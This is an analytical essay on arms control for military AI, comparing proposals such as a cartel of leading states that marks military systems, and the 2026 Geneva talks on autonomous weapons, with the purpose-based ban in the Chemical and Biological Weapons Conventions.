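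So the argument is strong against a treaty that tries to control general-purpose AI as such, but weaker against a ban on a particular weapon. In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe themselves suggested that states might do better to limit how they use AI than which AI they possess, although they would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done. In 2025 they added that policy can restore a distinction between military and civilian uses that technology erodes. The superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and the silos also happened to make the missiles recognisable. Governments could likewise run military AI on separate networks and distinct hardware, and Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies to set such standards.

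### A single substance or a suite of technologies

Lena Trabucco, of the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of law. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, she writes that states could clearly identify chemical agents and ban them, whereas AI covers a whole collection of technologies, many of which come from civilian industry. She lists four obstacles to regulating it:

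- States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.
- Armies can repurpose civilian algorithms.
- Major powers fear that limits would leave them behind in an arms race.
- Inspectors could count chemical stockpiles and watch their destruction, but algorithms leave few physical traces.

She adds that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

Her contrast understates how hard it was to separate chemical weapons from civilian chemistry. Chlorine and phosgene were weapons in the First World War and remain important industrial chemicals, which is why the CWC uses the general-purpose criterion, which defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose, and not a list of banned substances. AI weapons could in principle be defined by purpose too, even though AI has no single identifiable substance to ban.

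Trabucco's fourth obstacle is harder to answer. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent from a sample, and anyone holding large amounts of it has to explain why. No comparable test shows what the owner of a general-purpose model intends to do with it. Destroying a program is also less final, because a state could surrender one copy and keep another.

Trabucco still wants governments to adapt the law before a catastrophe forces them to, describing AI weapons as "too diffuse to ban outright, too consequential to ignore." Her other example is the expanding bullet, which flattens on impact and causes terrible wounds. States prohibited it in 1899, but many colonial powers argued that the rule covered only wars among Europeans. She takes this as a warning that a ban needs credible verification and must apply in every kind of war.

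In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) compares AGI with earlier information technologies and classes it as "non-kinetic", meaning that it does no physical damage until someone connects it to a weapon or to infrastructure. Binding treaties cover several technologies that can kill directly, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Governments have produced expert reports and confidence-building measures for the internet, technical regulations for the radio spectrum, and nothing for automation. Dumbacher sees no reason why AGI should be an exception.

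Dumbacher's comparison covers the enabling technologies that the 2023 dataset left out, but it has the weakness that Vaynman and Volpe warned of. States had so little reason to want a treaty on automation that the lack of one is weak evidence that it was impossible. Dumbacher also lists autonomy in warfare among the kinetic technologies, next to chemistry and biology. So far it has only a political declaration on responsible use, but her classification puts it in the group that states have sometimes managed to control.

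### "AI is not a weapon"

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, doubts that the world needs an AI treaty. His essay for the center responded to calls for new agreements after American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria. He wrote that "AI is not a weapon". It can improve existing weapons and may create new ones, but he thinks states should deal with this by amending the non-proliferation agreements they already have.

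This is largely right for biology, because the BWC's general-purpose criterion already covers a germ weapon that someone designs with AI. But amending a treaty is not an easy alternative to writing a new one, since many of the same governments would have to agree. An attempt to add a verification protocol to the BWC failed in the early 2000s. No treaty bans cyber weapons, so there is none to amend. Like AI, a microbe in a freezer is not a weapon until somebody means to use it as one, and states still wrote a treaty that covers microbes.

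Lewis's political argument is stronger. He says any agreement requires governments to share a sense of danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis, and to agree that the danger needs addressing. It also requires a small group of participants, including China. He thought these conditions were missing because China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously. China might also enter talks to slow the United States down. He recalls that in past talks on conventional arms, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

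He also thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to set lasting technical limits on it, like the range and payload limits in the Missile Technology Control Regime's export controls. He called demands for an international agreement premature.

Several analysts argue against waiting. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international bodies can design rules. Even successful treaties are slow to negotiate. The CWC opened for signature thirteen years after negotiations began in 1980. If governments wait until they understand AI fully, their armed forces may already depend on it when talks begin. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, written for the September 2026 meeting of the American and Chinese presidents, urged them to start work on AI and biological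 weapons immediately.

The United States and China also had more common ground than Lewis acknowledged. The think tank CNAS (2026) called military AI "the most tractable issue" between them, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. In 2024 the two governments agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. This is weak evidence against Lewis's claim that China would not engage. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangements are not arms control, because they have no verification or enforcement and don't restrain either country's AI. She compares them to the voluntary Cold War measures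 that reduced the risk of war by misunderstanding.

A few days before the summit, Kevin Allison predicted in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) that it would produce at best "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks", which is roughly what the two presidents agreed to.

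## The case for separating only some military uses of AI

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre) compares a complete ban on military AI to nineteenth-century governments declaring "No industrialization". From 1868 onwards, governments instead negotiated over particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, poison gas, aircraft and submarines. Some of those agreements failed, but not because the weapons were hard to define or because civilians used the same underlying technology.

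Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, and his former colleague Megan Lamberth think AI could follow the same pattern, with states giving up only a few military uses. This is compatible with most of Vaynman and Volpe's argument about the dead zone. In 2025, Vaynman and Volpe themselves proposed a version of this approach, in which the leading powers would make military AI recognisable and keep the option of limiting it later.

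### Why some weapons bans hold

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), the longer study behind the article, reviews attempts to restrain weapons from antiquity to the present. It concludes that success depends on whether states want a ban and can make it work.

States weigh a weapon's military value against what Scharre and Lamberth call its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to political stability. Military value usually counts for more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states with nuclear weapons have kept them because nothing else gives them the same political power. A bullet that leaves glass in the body, where X-rays can't find it, adds suffering without helping anyone win, so states found it easy to give up.

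Whether a ban can work depends on four conditions:

- **Clarity.** Everyone has to know where the line is. Complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.
- **Ability to comply.** Britain and Germany both began the Second World War trying not to bomb cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed.
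- **Verification.** States need some way to see whether others are complying, though their own intelligence services may be enough.
- **Number of states.** The fewer countries an agreement needs, the better its chances.

In war, states keep to agreements mainly because they fear retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. They also think it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding.

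Early bans have the advantage that armies don't yet depend on the weapon, but diplomats can easily misjudge how it will develop. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so the rule technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Maritime law required submarines to surface and give warning before sinking merchant ships, which left the submarines vulnerable to even lightly armed ones. The ban on blinding lasers also came early but has done better so far. It covers weapons designed to blind and sets no technical limits on lasers.

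### Which uses of AI could meet these conditions

AI as a whole is a poor candidate for arms control on nearly every count. Its definition is vague, many countries have it, and armed forces expect it to change warfare. Verification is difficult, since a weapon with advanced software may look just like one without it. Lamberth and Scharre suggest four things that states could regulate and check, but each has a weakness.

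| What states would check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Inspectors examine the code in a weapon | The owner can change the code after they leave |
| Physical features | A ban on all small armed drones, autonomous or not | Armies also lose the drones that nobody was worried about |
| Behaviour | Rules for how uncrewed ships act near other vessels | An update can change the behaviour, and many uses are invisible from outside |
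| Computing hardware | Controls on advanced AI chips | A trained model needs far less computing power to run, and copies spread quickly |

Physical limits look the most practical for weapons, because inspectors can check them without knowing what the software does. Several Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile, since nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Tegmark's idea of a minimum size and cost for autonomous weapons is similar. But a restriction has to be broad for inspectors to be able to check it, and armies that have come to rely on cheap drones would give up a great deal.

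The decision to launch nuclear weapons is a different case. Lamberth and Scharre point out that an adversary probably couldn't observe whether AI had a role in nuclear command. A promise to keep humans in charge, like the one the United States and China made in 2024, therefore fails on verification, but it does well on the other conditions. The rule is simple, few states need to keep it, and those states have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. A ban may not need much checking if no state badly wants to break it, but this is true of few military uses of AI.

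For the near term, Lamberth and Scharre recommend an agreement on incidents between autonomous vessels, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would get rivals used to cooperating without banning anything. They count more than fifteen meetings of the leading military powers on arms control between 1868 and 1938, and take this as a sign of how much patience even modest results require.

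### A cartel to mark military AI

Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would instead let states keep military AI but require them to make it recognisable. They doubt that one dominant power could impose such a rule, since Chinese firms such as DeepSeek built competitive models despite American controls on chips. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would leave out too many capable states and companies. So they propose a cartel, in which a small group of leading states and firms would set standards for itself and stricter conditions for everyone else.

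They leave the exact rules to later work, but give some preliminary examples:

- Every military system would carry a watermark, a cryptographic identifier built into the software. Civilian systems could carry one but would not have to.
- Military AI would run on distinct hardware, such as dedicated chips with features that civilian chips lack.
- Armed forces would develop and operate it on isolated networks, with no connection to civilian ones.
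- Military systems would have to show how they reach their decisions in a form that people can audit.

Members would audit one another's military systems and supply military AI and security guarantees only to countries that followed the standards. The exporting states in the Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly require their customers to accept safeguards on civilian nuclear technology.

Separating only some military uses is meant to stop AI from making ships, aircraft and other weapons harder to tell from civilian machines, so that states could still negotiate limits on those weapons. It would not limit how many AI weapons a state built or how powerful they were.

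The main precedent is the separation of missiles in silos from space rockets on open launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that this separation came from policies adopted for reasons unrelated to arms control. Civilian space agencies, for instance, kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground because they wanted to lift heavier payloads.

This history favours some of the proposed marks over others. A silo protected its owner's missiles, even if it also revealed information to foreign satellites. Isolated networks offer a similar benefit, because armed forces already want to protect their systems from hackers. A watermark doesn't benefit the army that uses it, so states would have to adopt it only for the sake of the agreement.

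Isolated networks also keep military and civilian machines apart, but both can run the same model. Vaynman and Volpe mention that in November 2024 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude model was running in a top-secret environment, where it helped the US nuclear weapons agency evaluate risks. Anthropic also sells Claude to the public.

### What firms and states would gain

Vaynman and Volpe give three reasons why companies have joined restrictive schemes. Some wanted higher prices, like timber companies whose wood carries the Forest Stewardship Council's certificate. Others feared exclusion, like the American chemical companies that stood to lose $600 million a year if they were shut out of the markets that the CWC regulated. Others needed help from governments. In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds to keep those that finance wars off the market, governments provide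 customs checks that no company could run on its own. AI companies might join a scheme for similar reasons, especially as governments are major customers and can set conditions for military contracts.

These examples explain why firms go along with a scheme that customers or governments already want, but not how such a scheme starts. An army will pay extra for marked AI only if its government has already decided that military AI should carry marks, so the proposal depends on states.

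Vaynman and Volpe argue that a state has reason to mark military systems it could gain by hiding, because an arsenal deters rivals only if they can see it. They also think that early transparency makes later cheating harder, as Iran found when it tried to conceal nuclear work after accepting safeguards. The argument is reasonable for armed ships and aircraft, which states like to show off anyway. It is weaker for tools that depend on surprise, such as software for breaking into an enemy's networks, because a rival that knew about them could defend against them.

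In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe accept that states will be tempted to cheat, and say a cartel could survive only if any secret lead were short and brought little advantage. In particular, the first state to build AGI must not gain a massive advantage that lets it eliminate its adversaries. The rules must also not expose companies' secrets in ways that weaken the participants. If these assumptions changed significantly, they write, the incentives to cheat could be too strong for anyone to agree in the first place.

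That is a large concession. Many people want to keep AGI out of weapons because they fear it would give its owner a decisive advantage. If they are right, the cartel would fail in the case that worries them most.

### What a mark would prove

A watermark on a military system shows that its owner admits to using it for military purposes, but it gives no information about an unmarked copy of the same model in another data centre. Hiding a second missile required building it and somewhere to keep it, whereas copying a model requires little more than storage space.

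An army might not need a member's model. Lamberth and Scharre note that an open-source equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared within 14 months and one of its image generator, DALL·E, within 15. They also note that Meta's LLaMA model leaked soon after Meta tried to restrict access to it. Anyone who has the files can run or retrain such a model without a mark.

To check that no unmarked copies were doing military work, inspectors would have to look inside civilian data centres as well as military ones. Vaynman and Volpe say states can't safely grant such intrusive access. Audits would work on declared systems but would miss the undeclared ones that a cheating state would use.

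Marks would be more useful on physical weapons. Lamberth and Scharre suggest fixing approved code in read-only memory or specialised chips, so that changing it would mean changing the hardware. If investigators recovered a drone without the required chip, they would have evidence of a breach without having to argue about what the software was for. Lamberth and Scharre also suggest fitting military systems with devices that report every software change, but an innocent update just before a conflict could look like a violation and make the crisis worse.

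### Agreements without oversight

States could still agree to limits on military AI even if nobody can verify them very well. They have often signed agreements without verification. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University and sorted them into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks compliance. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements were at the lowest level, with no oversight.

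They also found that 17 new agreements in the 1990s included independent verification, but none in the 2000s did. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues fear that military AI will be governed like biological weapons under the BWC, with signatures and voluntary reports but no verification.

The 40 per cent figure doesn't show how many of those agreements failed, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Lamberth and Scharre count the bans on land mines and cluster munitions as successes, although neither requires formal inspections. The categories are also rough. Wan and colleagues list the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles as achievements of independent inspection, but the superpowers used their own intelligence to monitor them.

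Wan and colleagues recommend the approach that produced the ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had stalled because any member could block a decision. In 2007 a group of frustrated states began separate negotiations, known as the Oslo Process. They committed to a shared goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories to the resulting treaty.

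The United States, Russia and China did not sign the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty has still damaged the reputation of states that use them, though they offer little evidence of how much. If a treaty on autonomous weapons were negotiated in the same way, the states developing those weapons would probably not join either. If Morrow is right that restraint in war depends on reciprocity, the treaty's members would find it hard to keep to it when fighting an enemy that had not joined.

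### Where the talks on autonomous weapons stand

The CCW is also the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. It dates from 1980 and has separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, including blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026, more than 70 states considered this work a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

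Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October a Peruvian diplomat due to chair one of the conference's committees proposed a slower timetable, with a draft by 2028. Six days later 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

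The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November and ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an "international instrument" and that states will then decide whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), while around 100 countries supported them.

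Because the CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, the majority could not overrule the objectors. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Tegmark complaining that states had agreed merely to talk "for the 14th year", while the Swiss chair called the result a significant step forward. Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW, as they did over cluster munitions.

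If Lamberth and Scharre are right that legal status matters little, the more serious problem in Geneva was that the United States and Russia were among those who objected. A voluntary code that both countries observed might restrain autonomous weapons more than a binding treaty that both refused to join. But neither government has accepted a specific limit in these talks, whether voluntary or binding.

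Even a strong treaty would leave out much of military AI. Wan and colleagues begin with the American missile strike that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues cite a *Military Times* investigation that identified Maven, an AI system the Pentagon uses to process intelligence, as a likely cause. Maven had relied on old data that still classed the school as a military compound. In their account, people were involved in the decision but deferred to the system, so a ban on weapons that act without people would probably not have applied.

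### How much of the biological and chemical precedent remains

Separating only some military uses of AI would keep the conventions' basic method, which is to forbid a military use and leave the science open, but it would lose most of their breadth. Each convention bans an entire class of weapon in all circumstances, whereas most of the proposals for AI would permit a weapon under some conditions, such as human control. Lamberth and Scharre found that conditional rules, such as those for submarines and bombers, had a worse record in war than complete bans. The United States also renounced biological weapons before there was a treaty against them, and no major military power has done the same with autonomous weapons.

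A state that has destroyed its nerve agents needs time and factories to replace them, but one that promised not to let AI choose targets would keep the model, the chips and the drones, and might be able to break its promise with a software update. Such an agreement would be closer to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas but let armies keep it. Britain and Germany were both parties to the protocol and held large stocks of gas throughout the Second World War.

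## Whether a ban can rest on purpose instead of technology

The BWC and the CWC went further than the Geneva Protocol by restricting what states could own. Both treaties rely on the general-purpose criterion, which bans any agent or toxic chemical unless its type and quantity fit a permitted purpose. A list of forbidden substances would have been easy to follow, but it would have outlawed materials that industry and medicine need and missed every poison chemists had yet to discover.

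If states wanted to treat AI as they treat biology and chemistry, they would need a rule of this kind that works for software.

### The wording in the two treaties

According to Perry Robinson's *The CWC Verification Regime* (1998), the CWC's negotiators copied the criterion from Article I of the BWC and set it out at greater length in Article II of the CWC.

Paragraph 2 of that article defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill people or animals, temporarily incapacitate them or permanently harm them. Its origin and method of production don't matter. The definition is wide enough to include many pesticides, medicines and industrial materials.

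Paragraph 1 classes all toxic chemicals, and the precursors used to make them, as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. The paragraph also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to harm people through a chemical's toxicity, and equipment specifically designed for use with them. Each item counts separately, so even an empty shell designed to carry nerve agent is a chemical weapon.

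Paragraph 9 lists four permitted purposes: peaceful work, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 blog post, points out that prohibition is the default. A chemical is a weapon if its owner has no purpose for it on the list of permitted purposes, and nobody has to show that it is a weapon by nature.

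### How type and quantity reveal a purpose

Inspectors can see what a government has and how much, but not what it intends. The best worked example comes from the American debate over ratifying the CWC. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996) includes a statement by Matthew Meselson and two lawyers, Abram Chayes and R. Justin Smith, about a stockpile of howitzer shells loaded with a riot control agent, such as tear gas.

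Chayes, Meselson and Smith compared the shells with each permitted purpose. Industry, farming, medicine and the police have no use for them. An army might conceivably need a few to train its troops to operate among toxic chemicals, but it wouldn't need a stockpile. The three could find no other military use that didn't amount to chemical warfare. They could therefore conclude from the type and number of shells that the stockpile was a chemical weapon, without a written order or a confession.

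Holding a biological agent or chemical of a type or in a quantity that fits no permitted purpose is strong evidence of a breach, but holdings that do fit one are only weak evidence of compliance.

Chlorine illustrates how a ban can rest on purpose instead of technology. The Trench puts world production at more than 55 million tonnes a year. Chlorine is neither a microbe nor a toxin, so the BWC doesn't cover it, but the BWC's wording would lead to the same results as the CWC's if it were applied to chlorine.

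| Where the chlorine is | Purpose | What type and quantity show | Under the CWC | Under the BWC's wording, if it covered chlorine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks at a water plant | Disinfecting water | Ordinary containers, in an amount that matches the water treated | Lawful | Peaceful justification |
| Tanks at a factory | Making other chemicals | A much larger amount, but one that matches the factory's output | Lawful | Peaceful justification |
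| A stock of filled shells | Harming people | Neither a water plant nor a factory needs shells | Chemical weapon | No justification |

The difficult case is a cylinder that somebody takes from the water plant to use in an attack. It becomes a weapon because its purpose changes, even though its contents and appearance stay the same. EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990* describes a 1990 attack in which the Tamil Tigers, a rebel group in Sri Lanka, used chlorine from a nearby paper mill against a fort. Al-Qaeda in Iraq later intercepted lorries carrying chlorine to Baghdad for water purification, and its chlorine attacks stopped when the Iraqi government halted the deliveries. In Syria, OPCW (2022) found reasonable grounds to believe that an industrial chlorine cylinder was used as a weapon in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016.

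An inspector who had counted the chlorine at the paper mill or on the lorries would have found nothing wrong. The general-purpose criterion makes such attacks unlawful for the CWC's members but gives little warning of them. It is much better at exposing preparations for large-scale war, because an army that plans to fight with gas needs filled munitions and quantities of chemicals it can't easily explain.

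### Why the Schedules do not limit the ban

The CWC lists chemicals on three Schedules, which govern declarations and inspections. States chose the chemicals by their toxicity, their history in chemical warfare and their commercial usefulness, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with "little or no peaceful purpose", as United Nations (2024) summarises the criteria. Chemicals on Schedule 2 have more commercial uses, and those on Schedule 3 have the most.

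Perry Robinson notes that each state is also limited to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. But the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the annex that contains them.

Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules. According to The Trench, the negotiators left it out because they didn't believe anyone would choose it as a weapon again and because the industry is too big to inspect. Botulinum toxins are also missing, although saxitoxin, another toxin with medical uses, is listed. Whether a chemical is on a Schedule is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular stock of it is legal.

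The ban covers toxic chemicals used as weapons even if they are not on the Schedules, but people often confuse the two. Novichoks, a family of Soviet-developed nerve agents, were not on the Schedules when attackers poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal with one in England in 2018. States added them afterwards, but using them as weapons was already illegal. Pearson had written in 2002, in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, that it was wrong to see omissions from the Schedules as a gap, because the Schedules "never could be" comprehensive. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* makes a similar mistake in warning that AI could help develop toxic chemicals "beyond the scope of the CWC". The ban would still apply to those chemicals even if they were not on the Schedules.

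The confusion is understandable, since most of the CWC's routine work concerns the Schedules. For the huge number of unlisted chemicals, the treaty requires each state to take "necessary measures" and mostly lets it decide what those are. Perry Robinson reported in 1998 that several important members still hadn't passed laws giving their national authorities the powers they needed. In 2002, Pearson wrote of an "unfortunate trend towards the narrowing of the scope" of the treaty. According to The Trench, Russia tends to emphasise the Schedules over the general-purpose criterion.

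The CWC combines a broad rule about purpose, which also covers new chemicals, with narrow lists that companies and inspectors can use. An AI treaty would probably need both, because a list of dangerous models would soon be out of date and companies would struggle to comply with a rule about purpose alone.

### Tear gas and the Moscow theatre

Chayes, Meselson and Smith chose tear gas as their example because American officials disagreed about its status. Stephen Ledogar, a US ambassador, had told the Senate that riot control agents were not chemical weapons, since the CWC defines them separately and forbids only their use as a method of warfare. On that reading, an army could produce and store as many tear gas shells as it liked, as long as it never fired them in war.

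They replied that tear gas causes temporary incapacitation, which makes it a toxic chemical under paragraph 2, so the general-purpose criterion applies to it. This fits the text better than Ledogar's reading. They also feared that armies which trained with tear gas shells would gradually return to worse agents. The result can look perverse, because a soldier may shoot an enemy but may not use tear gas on him, while the police may use it on a crowd at home. This is because the rule depends on what a chemical is for, and little on how much harm it does compared with other weapons.

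Chemicals that act on the central nervous system were a harder test for a ban based on purpose. In October 2002, Russian special forces used such chemicals as a fine airborne spray to end a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre. Quinn (2022), in *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*, reports that the chemicals killed 125 people. Russia could present this as law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose. But a government could also develop the same chemicals for war while saying they were for the police. The U.S. State Department has accused Iran and Russia of pursuing them for offensive purposes.

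On 1 December 2021, the CWC's members decided in OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) that using these chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement. Their scientific advisers had warned that such aerosols can have a very low safety margin, because they spread unevenly and people react to them differently. The decision doesn't affect any other permitted purpose, so hospitals can still use the same chemicals as anaesthetics. The members also asked the advisers to keep reviewing the science.

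Russia objected that the decision doesn't identify the chemicals it covers. According to TASS, its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told the OPCW that about 10,000 such substances are used in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and elsewhere. The decision restricts only one way of using them for one purpose, so it doesn't affect their use in farming or pharmacy. The objection would be serious if the decision banned the substances themselves.

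A stronger criticism is that the decision is too narrow. Quinn notes that the Red Cross and Bradford University wanted it to cover other means of delivery and chemicals that act on other parts of the body. In 1996, six years before the theatre siege, Chayes, Meselson and Smith had proposed a much simpler rule that would have settled the matter. Under it, apart from judicial punishments, the police could use a chemical for its toxicity only if the chemical met the treaty's definition of a riot control agent, which requires the effects to disappear soon after exposure.

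The episode shows that a rule about purpose needs somebody with the authority to interpret it. The members took nineteen years to agree on what "law enforcement" excluded in this one case, and they succeeded only because they could decide by vote. According to Quinn, 85 members voted in favour, 10 voted against, including Russia and China, and 33 abstained. Each member has one vote (OPCW 2021). The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any one of those ten could have blocked the decision there.

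### Research for defence

Defensive biological research is an even harder case, because its purpose is lawful but its materials may be the same as an attacker's. A laboratory needs the microbe that causes a disease to test a vaccine or a detector against it. The more thoroughly its scientists study a possible attack, the more their work resembles preparation for one. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* describes this blurring of defensive and offensive research as a disadvantage of a rule based on intent.

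The type of microbe is little help in judging a laboratory's purpose, since both kinds of laboratory hold dangerous ones. Quantity helps somewhat, because a defensive programme has no obvious need for a large stock. But microbes reproduce, so a government that keeps a small collection for vaccine research can grow more later, whereas one with a few grams of nerve agent has to manufacture more.

The CWC has the same problem with research on protection against nerve agents but handles it better. Its one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals means members don't have to argue about how much is reasonable, and OPCW inspectors can visit the laboratories. The BWC has no such limit or inspectors, so its members have to judge largely on trust whether a laboratory's work is really protective.

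If governments banned military AI but made a reasonable exception for protective work, they would find almost immediately that the exception covered a large part of military research on AI. To defend a network against AI-assisted hackers, its owner needs to know what an AI system can do to it, and the most direct way to find out is to build such a system and attack the network with it.

### Molecules that exist only on a computer

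In a 2022 study, Fabio Urbina and colleagues altered a commercial drug-discovery model so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by scientific advisers, says the model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic, including some with structures related to known chemical warfare agents.

The study became the standard example of how AI for chemistry might be misused, and the general-purpose criterion covers such misuse fairly well. Any of the new molecules made as a weapon would be illegal, whether or not it was on a Schedule. The CWC also forbids its members to "develop" chemical weapons, which arguably covers a government that has designed a molecule for that purpose but hasn't yet made it. Researchers who design one to warn people about the danger have a permitted purpose.

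At this stage, however, the rule's limits on type and quantity do almost nothing to make purpose easier to observe. A file of molecular structures weighs nothing and needs no special container, and the same file could serve a weapons designer or a scientist who wants to build a better detector.

The OPCW's advisers are more concerned about verification than about the law. They note that thousands of possible relatives of known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. They suggest that the OPCW use AI to look for dangerous chemicals and "blind spots" in the Schedules. They also warn that when people can design a molecule with AI and order the laboratory work remotely, monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give "only a partial picture".

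The OPCW's advisers therefore propose looking for signs of misuse in how people use the software, such as requests involving highly toxic structures without a legitimate reason, anonymous access for sensitive work, and rapid work on new precursors with no clear commercial or research justification. This would substantially change how outsiders infer purpose. Chayes, Meselson and Smith could infer it from a pile of shells, but the advisers would need records of what people asked the software to do.

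Such records are most useful when a company runs the software and can see its customers' requests. They are less useful when people run their own copy, as a government developing chemical weapons surely would.

### Military chemistry is still legal

The third purpose on the CWC's list lets armies keep their explosives and fuels, which matters for the comparison with AI. It even covers rocket fuels that are poisonous to the people who handle them, because armies use them for their energy.

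The BWC has no separate clause on military purposes, but the preventive and protective purposes it permits include much military medicine. Armed forces can vaccinate their soldiers and study the diseases that might infect them.

An explosive shell is as much a product of chemistry as a gas shell, but the CWC's negotiators did not try to ban it. If rules on AI followed this precedent exactly, armies would still use AI for nearly everything.

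The line between lawful and unlawful military chemistry is also unusually clear, because toxicity is a physical way of causing harm. A doctor can often tell whether gas or an explosion injured a patient, and a laboratory can test samples from the site. AI causes no distinctive kind of injury. A missile kills by blast whether a person or a model chose its target, so the crater and the wounds would not show whether AI was involved.

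### A purpose clause for AI

Writing the clause out helps show which parts of the chemical weapons version would still work for AI. The draft below is an illustration, and no government or campaign has proposed it. It follows Article II of the CWC as closely as the subject allows.

> **Illustrative draft**
>
> 1. A general-purpose AI model, or a system built on one, is an AI weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.
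> 2. The permitted purposes are:
>    - (a) industry, research, medicine, education and other peaceful work
>    - (b) protection against AI weapons
>    - (c) military work that does not depend on [...]
>    - (d) law enforcement

The first difficulty is that paragraph 1 attaches a purpose to an object. This works for chlorine because a tonne that goes into the water supply can't also go into a shell. But the same copy of a model can summarise medical records for one user while it helps another choose targets, and tomorrow different people may use it for something else. The clause would therefore have to regulate each use separately, and outsiders can't see most uses.

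"Type" has some meaning for AI, but mainly in extreme cases. A small model trained to recognise armoured vehicles and installed in a drone that steers itself into them is comparable to a howitzer shell full of tear gas. Such a model has no plausible civilian use. A general-purpose model is more like chlorine in an ordinary cylinder. It may be able to identify the same vehicles in a photograph because it has learned to identify almost everything, so its type is consistent with every purpose on the list.

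This suggests that the drafters would do better to copy a different part of Article II. The CWC's rule on munitions covers devices "specifically designed" to cause harm through toxicity. A similar rule on devices specifically designed to attack people or vehicles without human control would be fairly easy to write, and it would cover the drone but not the general-purpose model. Inspectors would still face the problem Lamberth and Scharre raised, that an update can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one.

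"Quantity" is a less useful test for AI. More nerve agent can poison more people, so the size of a stock is some evidence of what its owner is planning. But one copy of a model contains everything that a thousand copies do, and anyone who has one can easily make the others, so limiting each army to ten copies would be meaningless. Microbes already weakened the quantity test because they reproduce, but growing them still takes equipment, skill and time.

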